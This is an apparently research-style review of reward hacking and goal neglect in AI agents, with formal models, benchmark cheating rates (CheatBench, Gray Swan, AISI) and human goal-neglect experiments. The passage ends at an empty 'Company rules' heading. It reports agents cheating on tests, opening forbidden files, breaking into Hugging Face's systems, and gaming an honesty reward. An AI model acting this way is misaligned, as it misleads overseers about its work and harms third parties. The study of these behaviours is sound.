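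Wang and Huang apply this model to AI agents. Suppose that a coding agent divides 100 units of effort between passing tests (e₁), which the reward measures, and making the code readable (e₂), which it doesn't. Each kind of quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the designer values both equally, so the true value is √e₁ + √e₂. The agent gives weight λ to the test score and 1 − λ to the designer's goal. It therefore maximises

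λ√e₁ + (1 − λ)(√e₁ + √e₂) = √e₁ + (1 − λ)√e₂.

At the maximum, moving a little effort from one task to the other brings no gain, so the two slopes are equal:

1/(2√e₁) = (1 − λ)/(2√e₂), which gives e₂/e₁ = (1 − λ)².

When the agent cares only about the designer's goal (λ = 0), it divides its effort equally and achieves a true value of 14.1. At λ = 0.5, it spends a fifth of its effort on readability, and the true value falls to 13.4. At λ = 0.9, it spends about 1% on readability, and the true value falls to 10.9.

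Wang and Huang prove that some distortion of this kind occurs whenever λ is above 0 and the evaluation misses a dimension of quality. They call any such distortion reward hacking, using the term as broadly as *EvalSafetyGap* does. Their model explains why agents put too little effort into unmeasured work, but not why the true reward might collapse. Even an agent that completely ignores readability achieves a true value of 10, and giving any of these agents more effort to allocate improves the result.

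Wang and Huang also claim that hacking gets worse without bound as agents receive more tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality on which the agent can fail, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who writes five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 dimensions, but only 500 of the 5,050. Coverage therefore falls towards zero unless evaluation effort grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

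This argument shows that more requirements go unchecked, but it doesn't show that the distortion keeps growing. Wang and Huang rely on an earlier result for that step, but it proves only that some distortion exists. In their own model, the distortion can shrink as tools are added. If the two-task example is extended to all these dimensions with λ = 0.5, the agent loses about 1% of the achievable value with 10 tools, 3.5% with 100 tools and 0.5% with 1,000. The loss falls at 1,000 tools because the reward measures almost none of the dimensions and so diverts little effort from the rest.

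A developer might instead score the agent's whole performance with a single number. Whether the agent then skimps on some dimensions of performance depends on how well the score reflects each one. Wang and Huang object that one number gives feedback on only one dimension, but the true reward is also a single number, and an agent that maximised it would have no reason to skimp on anything.

More tools may still make hacking worse in other ways, such as by giving an agent more opportunities to tamper with its evaluation. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will put effort into making their work harder to evaluate. To test their claim about tools directly, they propose giving the same model more tools and measuring the quality of its work on dimensions that its evaluation does not cover.

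### How much information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a proxy must convey about the designer's preferences before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and it scores only outcomes. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

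One example is a coding agent that manages an energy grid's software. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

Their Theorem 1 uses three levels of true reward. The *contemporary value* V₀ is the best that a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. The *primordial value* V̄ is the best expected result of maximising a reward unrelated to those preferences, and it is usually much lower. The safety threshold V† lies between them. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

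I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left-hand side is the *mutual information* between the true reward r* and the proxy r̂, the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the unrelated reward. The KL term is the divergence between two weighted coins that come up heads with the probabilities shown. It reflects the information needed to identify a safe outcome and grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

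An outcome's *attainability* is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to work as a contingency plan, with a safe choice for each situation. The factor 1/p is roughly the number of entries in this plan.

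Marklund and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simple case, to which we add numbers. Every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Each outcome independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being safe. The outcomes are divided at random into a million lists, and only one list will turn out to be attainable, so p is one in a million. Once the agent knows which list is attainable, it picks the outcome on that list with the highest proxy reward.

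If the proxy carries no information, this outcome is safe 0.1% of the time. Raising the figure to 50% takes an average of at least

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4 bits

for each list. Information about one list doesn't help with another, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits in total. With 400,000 bits, the agent would reach a safe outcome at most about 8% of the time. A policy chosen at random could do much better, because the model allows ordinary policies to lead to safe outcomes far more often than 0.1% of the time. The danger therefore comes from the agent's competence at pursuing the wrong outcome.

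Collecting four million bits is feasible. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons. For a realistic coding agent, however, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict any other. Human preferences aren't independent in this way, since the rule "never alter the simulator" excludes an enormous number of bad outcomes in four words. More generally, a proxy never needs more bits than a full description of the true reward. If a few billion bits could describe what people want, that many would be enough, however small p was.

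Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and partly address it in their Theorem 2. The theorem groups outcomes into cells, where outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward and different cells have independent rewards. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance that the agent can reach the most attainable cell. They argue that this need not make p much larger. If each policy leads to a definite outcome, and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, reaching the cell is exactly as hard as reaching any one outcome in it.

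The reply depends heavily on that last condition. Suppose instead that a cell contains 10 million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, so the agent can almost certainly reach at least one. The factor 1/p falls from a million to about 1, and the minimum falls from 4 million bits to about 4. There are probably many ways to achieve a broad goal such as keeping the power on without touching the simulator, so the very large estimates are less convincing. Marklund and colleagues call their form of generalisation extreme and leave other forms to future work.

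The theorem also applies only to an agent that fully maximises a fixed proxy. Marklund and colleagues note that AI systems whose parameters are frozen after training don't explicitly do this. They suggest updating the proxy as the agent works. They also prove that an agent under limited optimisation pressure can do better than V₀ even when its proxy carries little information.

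## How often current AI agents hack their rewards

Several organisations measured reward hacking in 2026 by giving AI agents tasks that contained a shortcut and counting how often the agents took it. The rates ranged from under 1% to nearly 80%. Finished models receive no training reward during these tests, so the proxy reward here is the task's own sign of success, such as a checker's verdict or a place on a leaderboard.

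### CheatBench

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and reports results for nine agents as of September 2026. The benchmark covers ten kinds of task, including mathematical research, business documents, board games and software repair. Most of the tasks combine a context in which the user clearly expects honest work, a clue that leads to a shortcut, and a defined act that counts as cheating. In one task, the agent competes in a tournament where it must use what is visible in a photograph to work out where it was taken. The photograph's metadata points to a file of reference coordinates. The agent isn't penalized for noticing the pointer, but trying to open the file counts as cheating, even if the agent later admits it.

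The researchers measure two of the ten categories differently. For software repair, they plant nothing and count the agents that search the project's history or the internet for the existing fix. For sycophancy, they measure how far an agent's probability estimates shift towards the user's opinions or investments, so that score is not a rate of cheating. The overall figure weights all ten categories equally.

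Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating score, at 11%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 78%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 39%, and four of the other agents scored between 70% and 75%. Individual agents also varied widely between categories. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated on every business-document task but in only 2% of board games. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the categories, but it opened planted proofs in 62% of the mathematics tasks.

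These rates mostly describe agents whose honest work keeps failing. In several categories, the task looked possible but an honest agent could not succeed. The photograph checker compares answers with random coordinates instead of the real location, and a checker for counting jigsaw pieces rejects the correct count. Phan and colleagues wanted to see what agents do when honest work is difficult, so an agent with a high hacking rate may still behave honestly on tasks it can complete.

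### Gray Swan's tracker

The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, includes much lower rates. Its reward-hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives much higher rates for two other models, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's own announcement (2026) gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for a slightly different set of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Gray Swan also does private testing for AI laboratories, but it pays for the public evaluations itself.

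| Model | CheatBench, September 2026 | Gray Swan, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |
| Claude Fable | 46% (version 5.1) | 4.1% (version 5.2) |
| GPT Astra | 47% (version 6) | 0.8% (version 6.2) |

Both benchmarks put Opus 5.5 far below Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The benchmarks differ most on Fable and Astra, which their developers updated between the tests. The updates may have helped, but they can't explain the whole difference, because Gray Swan's announcement also lists GPT-6 Astra among the models below 10%.

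An average over 25 scenarios can also mislead. A rate of 4.1% might mean that a model hacks almost every time in one scenario and hardly ever in the others, or that it hacks occasionally in all of them. Developers could fix the first much more easily. Gray Swan argues in its report, quoted by TechRadar, that the rate should be very close to zero because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. At 0.8% per opportunity, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would have a 55% chance of hacking at least once.

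### Cheating in tests of hacking skill

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests and published its findings in July 2026. In each test, a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the test's scope or against its rules. AISI used a second language model to flag cheating attempts in each transcript.

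Every model that AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models in the study and reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. It found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated. Asking the models was a poor way to detect cheating, because they did not consistently acknowledge it and described it as wrong less than half the time.

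The most serious known case also began with a test of hacking skill. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to a benchmark. The intrusion did not improve their score, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents used "a substantial amount of inference compute" to get internet access (OpenAI, 2026), which makes the case relevant to proposals to penalize agents for the compute they use.

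### Why the rates differ

Much depends on whether the task explicitly forbids the shortcut. CheatBench usually leaves this to common sense, on the grounds that an interviewer doesn't list every form of cheating and that an explicit ban suggests someone is checking. To measure the effect of a ban, Phan and colleagues added one of two short reminders to the prompts. The averages below, from September 2026, leave out the game of Go:

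| Agent | Original prompt | "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work." | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

A short reminder not to cheat cut GPT-6 Astra's cheating score by more than 90%, so differences in wording alone could produce a gap as large as the one between CheatBench and Gray Swan's tracker. The reminder may have made clear that the user minded cheating, which the model had been unsure of, or it may have alerted the model that it was being checked. Neither possibility explains why Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated more than half the time after being told not to.

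The rate of hacking also varies between sets of tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model hacked in 0.7% of runs on the HCAST tasks and more than 43 times as often on the RE-Bench tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

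A task that is obviously impossible seems to encourage cheating, perhaps because the agent can't tell what the user expects. Phan and colleagues repeated another group's chess test, in which the agent could secretly consult a chess program. The original prompt asked the agent to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do without help. When the researchers reworded that request to ask about the agent's ability against "other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15% and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the fall for GPT-6 Astra is too large to explain by chance.

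Researchers also differ in what they count as cheating. An audit of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, found that agents had cheated in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%, by finding published solutions or overwriting tests. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), which describes that audit, also counts failed attempts to cheat and probing of the test infrastructure. It counts a web search as cheating if the query names the challenge, even if the agent never downloads a solution. The narrower count is suited to measuring how far cheating inflated the scores. Failed attempts are as informative as successful ones about how an agent is disposed to behave.

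Benchmark results depend on both the model and its *harness*, the software that connects the model to its tools. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 42% of the time in Meta's own harness and 97% of the time in a general-purpose one, averaged over the nine CheatBench categories that use tools. For GPT-6 Astra, the choice of harness made little difference overall (52% and 49%). Older models cheated less on matched tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues and acted on a smaller share of those they found, so a low cheating rate can reflect poor searching as well as restraint.

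### A rule stated and then broken

One transcript that Phan and colleagues published is hard to classify. Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, had to design a protein that binds to a given target, so that a manager could assess its abilities. A leftover log contained the location of a colleague's designs. After the checker had rejected seven of the model's attempts, the model found the colleague's file. It wrote in its reasoning that it should not look at the file or copy it, because using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities, but its next command displayed the beginning of the file.

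This fits the definition of goal neglect because the model had worked out the requirement and stated it one step before breaking it, although nobody had explicitly forbidden it to read the file. It also looks like attempted reward hacking, because the colleague's designs would have satisfied the checker. The published excerpt ends when the model reads the file, so it doesn't show whether the model completed the hack by submitting a copied design. The episode is probably best described as goal neglect during an attempted hack.

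It is a weak example of neglect on its own because the model had something to gain. The model may have considered the rule and decided to break it, rather than lost track of it. The published reasoning is a summary, so it may omit a change of mind between the two steps. A cleaner test would have the checker accept the model's own design first and leave the colleague's file in place, so that an agent would gain nothing by opening it.

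Other models show the same pattern. Rogero notes that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat while referring to them in their reasoning. Rogero also cites a study in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. But AISI found that models often didn't reason about their cheating at all, so in many cases an observer couldn't use written reasoning to tell deliberate hacking from neglect.

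### Training with known loopholes

Benchmarks test finished models, so they reveal little about where the behaviour comes from. Some researchers have instead trained models on tasks with a known loophole. *Steering RL Training* describes an experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. The model could earn its reward by solving a problem or by overwriting the function that ran the tests. In every run the researchers observed, it learned to hack within about 80 to 100 training steps, then hacked 79% of the time in evaluation.

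Loopholes don't always have this effect. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models from the same Qwen family trained on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. They learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects that these models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another, whereas OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalize it much more readily. One loophole that works on every problem may also be easier to learn than 26 different ones. The slow learning is consistent with the proof by Shang and colleagues about exploits that the starting policy rarely produces.

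In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment on whether a model that learns to hack its training tasks also starts to misbehave in other ways. It used coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments. When the model learned to hack them, misaligned behaviour increased on all six evaluations. Telling the model that hacking was acceptable almost completely removed the blatant misalignment, according to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*. Anthropic calls this "inoculation prompting" and already uses it in training Claude. The result suggests that the wider misbehaviour depends on how the model interprets the hack, but it does not show that permission makes hacking itself less common.

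Phan and colleagues cite a second Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which training in deliberately vulnerable environments produced agents that attacked third-party systems in simulated tests to get higher rewards. They also mention that Anthropic rolled back a training run in its own model development after agents learned to address reviewers that their instructions never mentioned, and to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

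Hacking can spread to more harmful tasks. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models to hack on tasks where the harm would be minor. The rate of successful hacking on tasks with serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so hacking may spread less in real work.

### What the rates leave open about causes

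The training experiments show that rewarding a loophole can produce hacking, but not that this is why any particular released model hacks. OpenAI came closer to showing this in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. It found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced this cheating. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour. It also attributes the behaviour to the agents' persistence when tasks seemed impossible, which could lead to cheating even if training had never rewarded a hack. To separate these causes, researchers would need a comparable training run in which cheating earned no reward.

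AISI found no trend between capability and how often models cheat, and infers that training methods, including alignment training, have a large effect on the rate. This is reasonable, but AISI didn't vary the training itself, and the models also differ in their data and other respects. The rate also doesn't show whether an agent hacks out of reinforced habit or because it is reward-seeking.

Low rates may also understate reward hacking, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model with the 0.8% rate, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. On CheatBench, however, agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated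 in 75% of episodes, compared with 62% for the rest. This comparison is also inconclusive, because an agent can remark on the bait only after finding it, and finding it gives the agent more opportunity to cheat.

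## What goal neglect is

*Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (Duncan, Emslie and colleagues, 1996) defines goal neglect as disregard of a task requirement that a person has understood and remembered. To the person, it is as if the requirement had slipped their mind, though they can say afterwards exactly what they should have done. Unlike an agent that hacks its reward, which gains at least a better score, the person may gain nothing by leaving out part of the task.

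Researchers first described the problem in patients with damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead. *The central executive component of working memory*, Duncan and Baddeley's report to the US Air Force from about 1991, gives two examples. Some patients of the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria were told to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" without trying to raise it. Another patient, who was given scissors and string and told not to cut yet, began cutting at once and carried on while saying, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it." Such episodes were too unpredictable to study, so Duncan and Baddeley looked for a task that would produce them more often.

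### The letter-monitoring task

Each trial of their task lasts only a few seconds:

1. The screen shows WATCH LEFT or WATCH RIGHT for one second.
2. Ten pairs of letters or digits appear one after another, at 0.4 seconds per pair. The participant reads aloud the letters on the chosen side and ignores the digits.
3. A plus or minus sign appears for 0.2 seconds. Plus means watch the right side from now on, and minus means watch the left.
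4. Three more pairs appear, and the last two are letters.

In one sample trial, the screen shows WATCH RIGHT and then, among the digits, the letter pairs X E, B C, H A, L Q and T M. The participant should say E, C, A, Q, M. If a minus sign comes next, followed by N F and R Y, the participant should say N and R. A participant who neglects the sign says F and Y.

On half the trials, the sign points to the side the participant is already watching, so ignoring it doesn't cause an error. Duncan and Baddeley therefore scored the trials in sets of four, with two of each kind. To pass a set, a participant had to get at least one trial of each kind right.

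They also tried to rule out forgetting. Participants had to explain the two signs correctly before starting. Labels reading PLUS and MINUS lay on the table to their right and left throughout, and the experimenter asked for the rule again after the first 12 trials.

All 90 adults, aged 29 to 47, repeated the rule correctly. Seventy-three passed at least two of the first three sets, but 15 passed none, and 14 of those 15 stayed on the side where they had started.

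It is unlikely that these people failed because the pairs changed too quickly for them to switch sides in time. Of the 16 people who had not yet passed a set, only one passed the third. The researchers then had everyone repeat the rule and began asking half of them about the sign after every trial. Six of the remaining 15 passed the next set. In a separate group of 41 people aged 60 to 70, even those who had kept failing used the sign correctly once the experimenter pointed out their mistakes.

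### Fluid intelligence and the frontal lobes

Neglect is closely linked to *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which Duncan and Baddeley measured with a set of shape puzzles called the Culture Fair test. People who scored more than one standard deviation below average almost always failed the whole first round of letter monitoring, while nobody who scored more than one standard deviation above average did, although both groups were small. The correlation between failing and making errors on the test was 0.38 among the 90 adults and 0.54 in the older group. Failing had a correlation of only 0.05 with vocabulary in the older group, so poor verbal knowledge probably isn't the cause.

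In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (2012), Duncan, Schramm and colleagues gave 88 adults two tasks with five new rules each. Accuracy in following the rules correlated at 0.57 with fluid intelligence, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for four traditional memory tests, such as repeating a string of digits. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if a person responded correctly on fewer than a quarter of the trials where it applied. On average, people neglected 28% of the rules. In 65% of these cases, the person could still state the rule at the end. The other 35% may have been forgetting, but leaving out the rules people could not recall did not change the correlation.

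Frontal-lobe damage seems to make neglect much more common. Five of the seven patients Duncan and Baddeley tested failed the first round of letter monitoring, compared with 15 of the 90 adults without such damage. This is a very small sample of patients, but a later experiment also points to the frontal lobes. In *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities*, Arabacı, Cakir and Parris (2024) applied magnetic pulses to the left prefrontal cortex of 26 young adults, and a sham treatment on another day. Participants neglected the sign less after the real treatment when the researchers controlled for age and fluid ability. They also did better on a separate memory test, so the pulses may have improved memory or attention in general.

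Low fluid intelligence may not explain all goal neglect after frontal damage. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises studies of patients with several frontal disorders. Differences in fluid intelligence fully explained the patients' poor results on a card-sorting test, but not on tests of multitasking, which require people to keep one goal in mind while working on others.

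### The task model

How much people neglect also depends on how many rules they have learned, including rules they know they won't need. In an experiment that Duncan and colleagues published in 2008, participants saw pairs of digits inside coloured shapes. If the shapes matched in either colour or form, but not both, participants had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise, they had to do nothing. One group had also learned and practised a second task, adding up any digits that had no shapes around them. The researchers told this group that no such digits would appear, and both groups then did the same task. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) reports that the group with the extra instructions was much more likely to neglect a rule, for example by pressing a key when the shapes matched in both ways.

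Both groups had the same workload during the task, so workload can't explain this difference. Duncan and colleagues proposed instead that people turn instructions into a *task model*, a structure in memory that controls what they do. Requirements compete for limited room in the task model. As the instructions grow, some requirements become too weak to guide behaviour, although the person can still recall them when asked.

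An earlier result from Duncan and Baddeley fits this account. Their participants monitored letters and, as a second task, pressed a key whenever a dot appeared. Those who heard the dot instructions first missed an average of 3.2 dots in the first 12 trials, while those who heard them last missed 6.6. The groups were small, and the order of instructions made no difference to neglect of the plus and minus signs.

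*Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* (Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan, 2017) reports a milder effect. Its 36 participants learned either two or four rules for spotting target pictures, but applied only one rule at a time. With four rules, people with lower fluid intelligence missed more targets, and their frontal and parietal brain regions responded less to the important pictures. Everyone recalled the rules perfectly. Errors stayed between 1% and 4%, so these were occasional slips, not the complete neglect that Duncan and Baddeley saw.

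Bhandari and Duncan have since revised the account. They gave people tasks with two separate parts and added rules to one part or the other, keeping the total number of rules the same. Accuracy on the trials most sensitive to neglect was 83% when the extra rules belonged to the same part as the rule being tested, and 92% when they belonged to the other part. People seem to have most trouble with a rule when they can't easily separate it from other rules.

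In the same experiments, people who went on to fail badly started with about a 40% chance of responding correctly, which fell almost to zero over the first ten or so trials as they settled into a wrong routine. This suggests that people lose the rule when they first try to act on the instructions, whereas the 2008 account assumed they lose it while listening to them.

### A rival explanation

A rival explanation is that people start with the right goal but fail to keep it in mind. The evidence comes mainly from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word, such as GREEN in blue type. When most of the words match their colours, reading them usually gives the right answer, and little in the task reminds people that the goal is to name the colour. Kane and Engle argued in 2003 that people with low working-memory capacity, who have trouble keeping information in mind despite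 distractions, tend to lapse into reading the words in this situation.

Hood, Charbonneau and Hutchison, in *Once Established, Goal Reminders Provide Long-Lasting and Cumulative Benefits*, tested this by having people stop every 24 trials to say a sentence aloud. One group said the goal, "name the color not the word", and another said something irrelevant. People with low working-memory capacity made more Stroop errors in the second group, but not in the first. In another experiment, where each person said both kinds of sentence at different times, the reminders had no consistent benefit.

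The effect of reminders doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because reminders also helped people who had ignored the plus and minus signs. The 2008 experiment favours the task model, since it is unclear why a rule that never applies would stop people keeping the others in mind. But limited room for rules doesn't easily explain errors in the Stroop task, which has only one simple rule. Goal neglect may be two different failures with the same name, and Bhandari and Duncan say it is unclear how closely they are related. People might also ignore a rule to avoid the effort of following it.

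### Five conditions

The experiments on letter monitoring suggest five conditions for calling a failure goal neglect:

1. The agent received the requirement as part of its task.
2. The agent understood it.
3. The agent could still report it.
4. The agent was able to meet it.
5. The agent did not act on it.

Bhandari and Duncan add two criteria for identifying goal neglect in people, that it correlates strongly with fluid intelligence and that it depends on how complex the instructions are. These criteria may not apply to software.

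An agent that has forgotten part of its task does not meet the third condition. If a coding agent cannot say whether its task included a changelog entry, it has forgotten the entry rather than neglected it. The fourth condition rules out agents that are unable to do what was asked, such as one without permission to edit the changelog. Pointing out the omission is a good test of ability, because an agent that then writes the entry could probably have written it before.

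Goal drift differs from goal neglect mainly in its timing. Drift is a gradual departure from a goal over a long task, whereas 15 people in the letter-monitoring experiment ignored the sign from the start. The two can overlap. An agent that wrote changelog entries for its first 20 repairs and then gradually stopped has drifted, and if it can still state the requirement, it is also neglecting that goal.

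Deliberate underperformance is harder to distinguish from goal neglect, because an agent that does badly on purpose can meet all five conditions. A reminder may not reveal the difference either, since such an agent may start to comply once it knows somebody is checking. A better test is to change what the agent stands to gain. If it omits the entry only when poor work benefits it, for example by sparing it further assignments, the omission is probably deliberate. Duncan's participants had no obvious reason to get the letters wrong.

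### Goal misgeneralisation and CoinRun

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation is the agent in the video game CoinRun that ran to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in their paper *CoinRun*. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, giving it a reward of 1 for reaching the coin, and then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

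The agent collected the coin in 59% of the new levels, compared with 55.5% for a simple program that only moved right and jumped at random. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and jumped against it indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

The formal definition uses two rewards. R is the true reward, which here pays for the coin, and R′ is another reward, which pays for reaching the right-hand end. Write π(R) and π(R′) for policies that maximise each one. The agent's policy π shows goal misgeneralisation if

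in the training levels, π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R), and

in the new levels, π ≈ π(R′) but π ≉ π(R).

In other words, the agent behaves throughout as if it were maximising R′, and in training nobody could tell this apart from maximising R.

This is not goal neglect, because nobody gave the agent an instruction about the coin that it could understand or report. For the same reason, a reminder would not help. Armstrong and colleagues, who were promoting their own company's method, had to change the agent's goal. Their software identified the two candidate goals, a person would pick the right one, and further training on that goal raised the success rate to 72%.

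The distinction is less clear in language models because they can state goals that they don't pursue. A coding agent might have learned in training to treat passing the tests as its goal, and still be able to repeat the instruction to add a changelog entry. If it leaves out the entry, it meets all five conditions for neglect, and the cause may be misgeneralisation.

### Neglect beside reward hacking

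An agent can hack its reward, neglect a goal, do both or do neither. Take again the coding agent that has to repair the calculation of delivery charges and add a changelog entry that no test covers:

| | The agent writes the changelog entry | The agent drops the entry, though it can still state the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes no shortcut | It repairs the function and records the repair: neither failure | It repairs the function but records nothing: goal neglect |
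| The agent takes a shortcut | It hard-codes the charges that the tests expect and records a "repair": reward hacking | It hard-codes the charges and records nothing: both failures |

The columns concern the changelog requirement because taking the shortcut doesn't in itself break it. In other cases, a single act can be both neglect and an attempted hack. For example, Claude Opus 5 opened a colleague's protein designs after writing that it should not, and the rule it broke was the one that prohibited the shortcut.

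Whether goal neglect raises an agent's score also depends on how the reward is defined. An agent gains nothing by omitting a changelog entry if the score ignores the changelog. But if the score subtracts a penalty for every token, the omission raises the score and begins to look like reward hacking.

### From people to machines

Duncan's methods carry over well to coding agents. A researcher can check that an agent understands the changelog instruction, see whether it writes the entry, and ask about the requirement afterwards. The researcher can also add instructions that never apply while keeping the work itself the same, as in the 2008 experiment. Asking a person about a rule halfway through a task reminds them of it, but a researcher can question a copy of an agent and let the original continue without the reminder.

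A language model's ability to report a requirement means less than a person's, because the model can usually copy the instruction from the text it is processing, while a person has to recall it from memory. A correct report therefore rules out forgetting, but is weak evidence that the requirement influenced the agent's work.

Duncan and colleagues found that neglect appears when a task is new, imposes several requirements at once and gives people little feedback about their errors. Coding agents often work under similar conditions, and they get no feedback at all on a changelog entry that no test checks. This is a good reason to look for neglect in language models, and researchers have begun to do so.

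For language models, these explanations are so far only analogies. Language models have no frontal lobes, and a correlation between people's scores on two tests doesn't predict how models will differ from one another. If adding rules made a language model drop requirements, the result would resemble the human one, but it wouldn't show that the language model builds anything like a task model. It might instead have learned to skip changelog entries over thousands of training tasks that never rewarded them. Duncan's participants had only just learned their task, so they had no such habit.

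## How language-model agents neglect goals they can state

Language models often fail to follow instructions. Such a failure counts as goal neglect only if the model understood the instruction, could still state it, and was able to follow it. Few experiments check all three conditions. The best evidence comes from transcripts in which a model writes down what a rule requires and then breaks it.

### A move refuted and then played

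Atomic chess uses the same board, pieces and notation as ordinary chess, but a capture also destroys pieces on the neighbouring squares. In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions where the best move under ordinary rules is a severe blunder under atomic rules. They scored each move by how much it lowered the player's estimated chance of winning. The average loss was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under atomic rules as under ordinary rules, even when the prompt stated the atomic rule in full.

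Co and Konuganti found a recurring pattern in the models' reasoning that they call *unpropagated refutation*, in which the model works out that a move would be a blunder under the atomic rule and then plays it. This shows that the model understood the rule and could report it. The model could also have avoided the blunder by playing something else. The failure might still reflect limited ability, because a model that thought every other move was worse would have had a reason to play the refuted one.

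The loss figures also include moves where the model miscalculated the explosion or never considered it, so they don't measure how common neglect is. Co and Konuganti's *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* reports that performance collapsed without the rule in the prompt, so the models were making some use of it. The gap was also hidden in positions not filtered for conflict, presumably because a familiar move is often good under both sets of rules. A benchmark can therefore miss this failure if its rules rarely conflict with a model's habits.

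### Company rules

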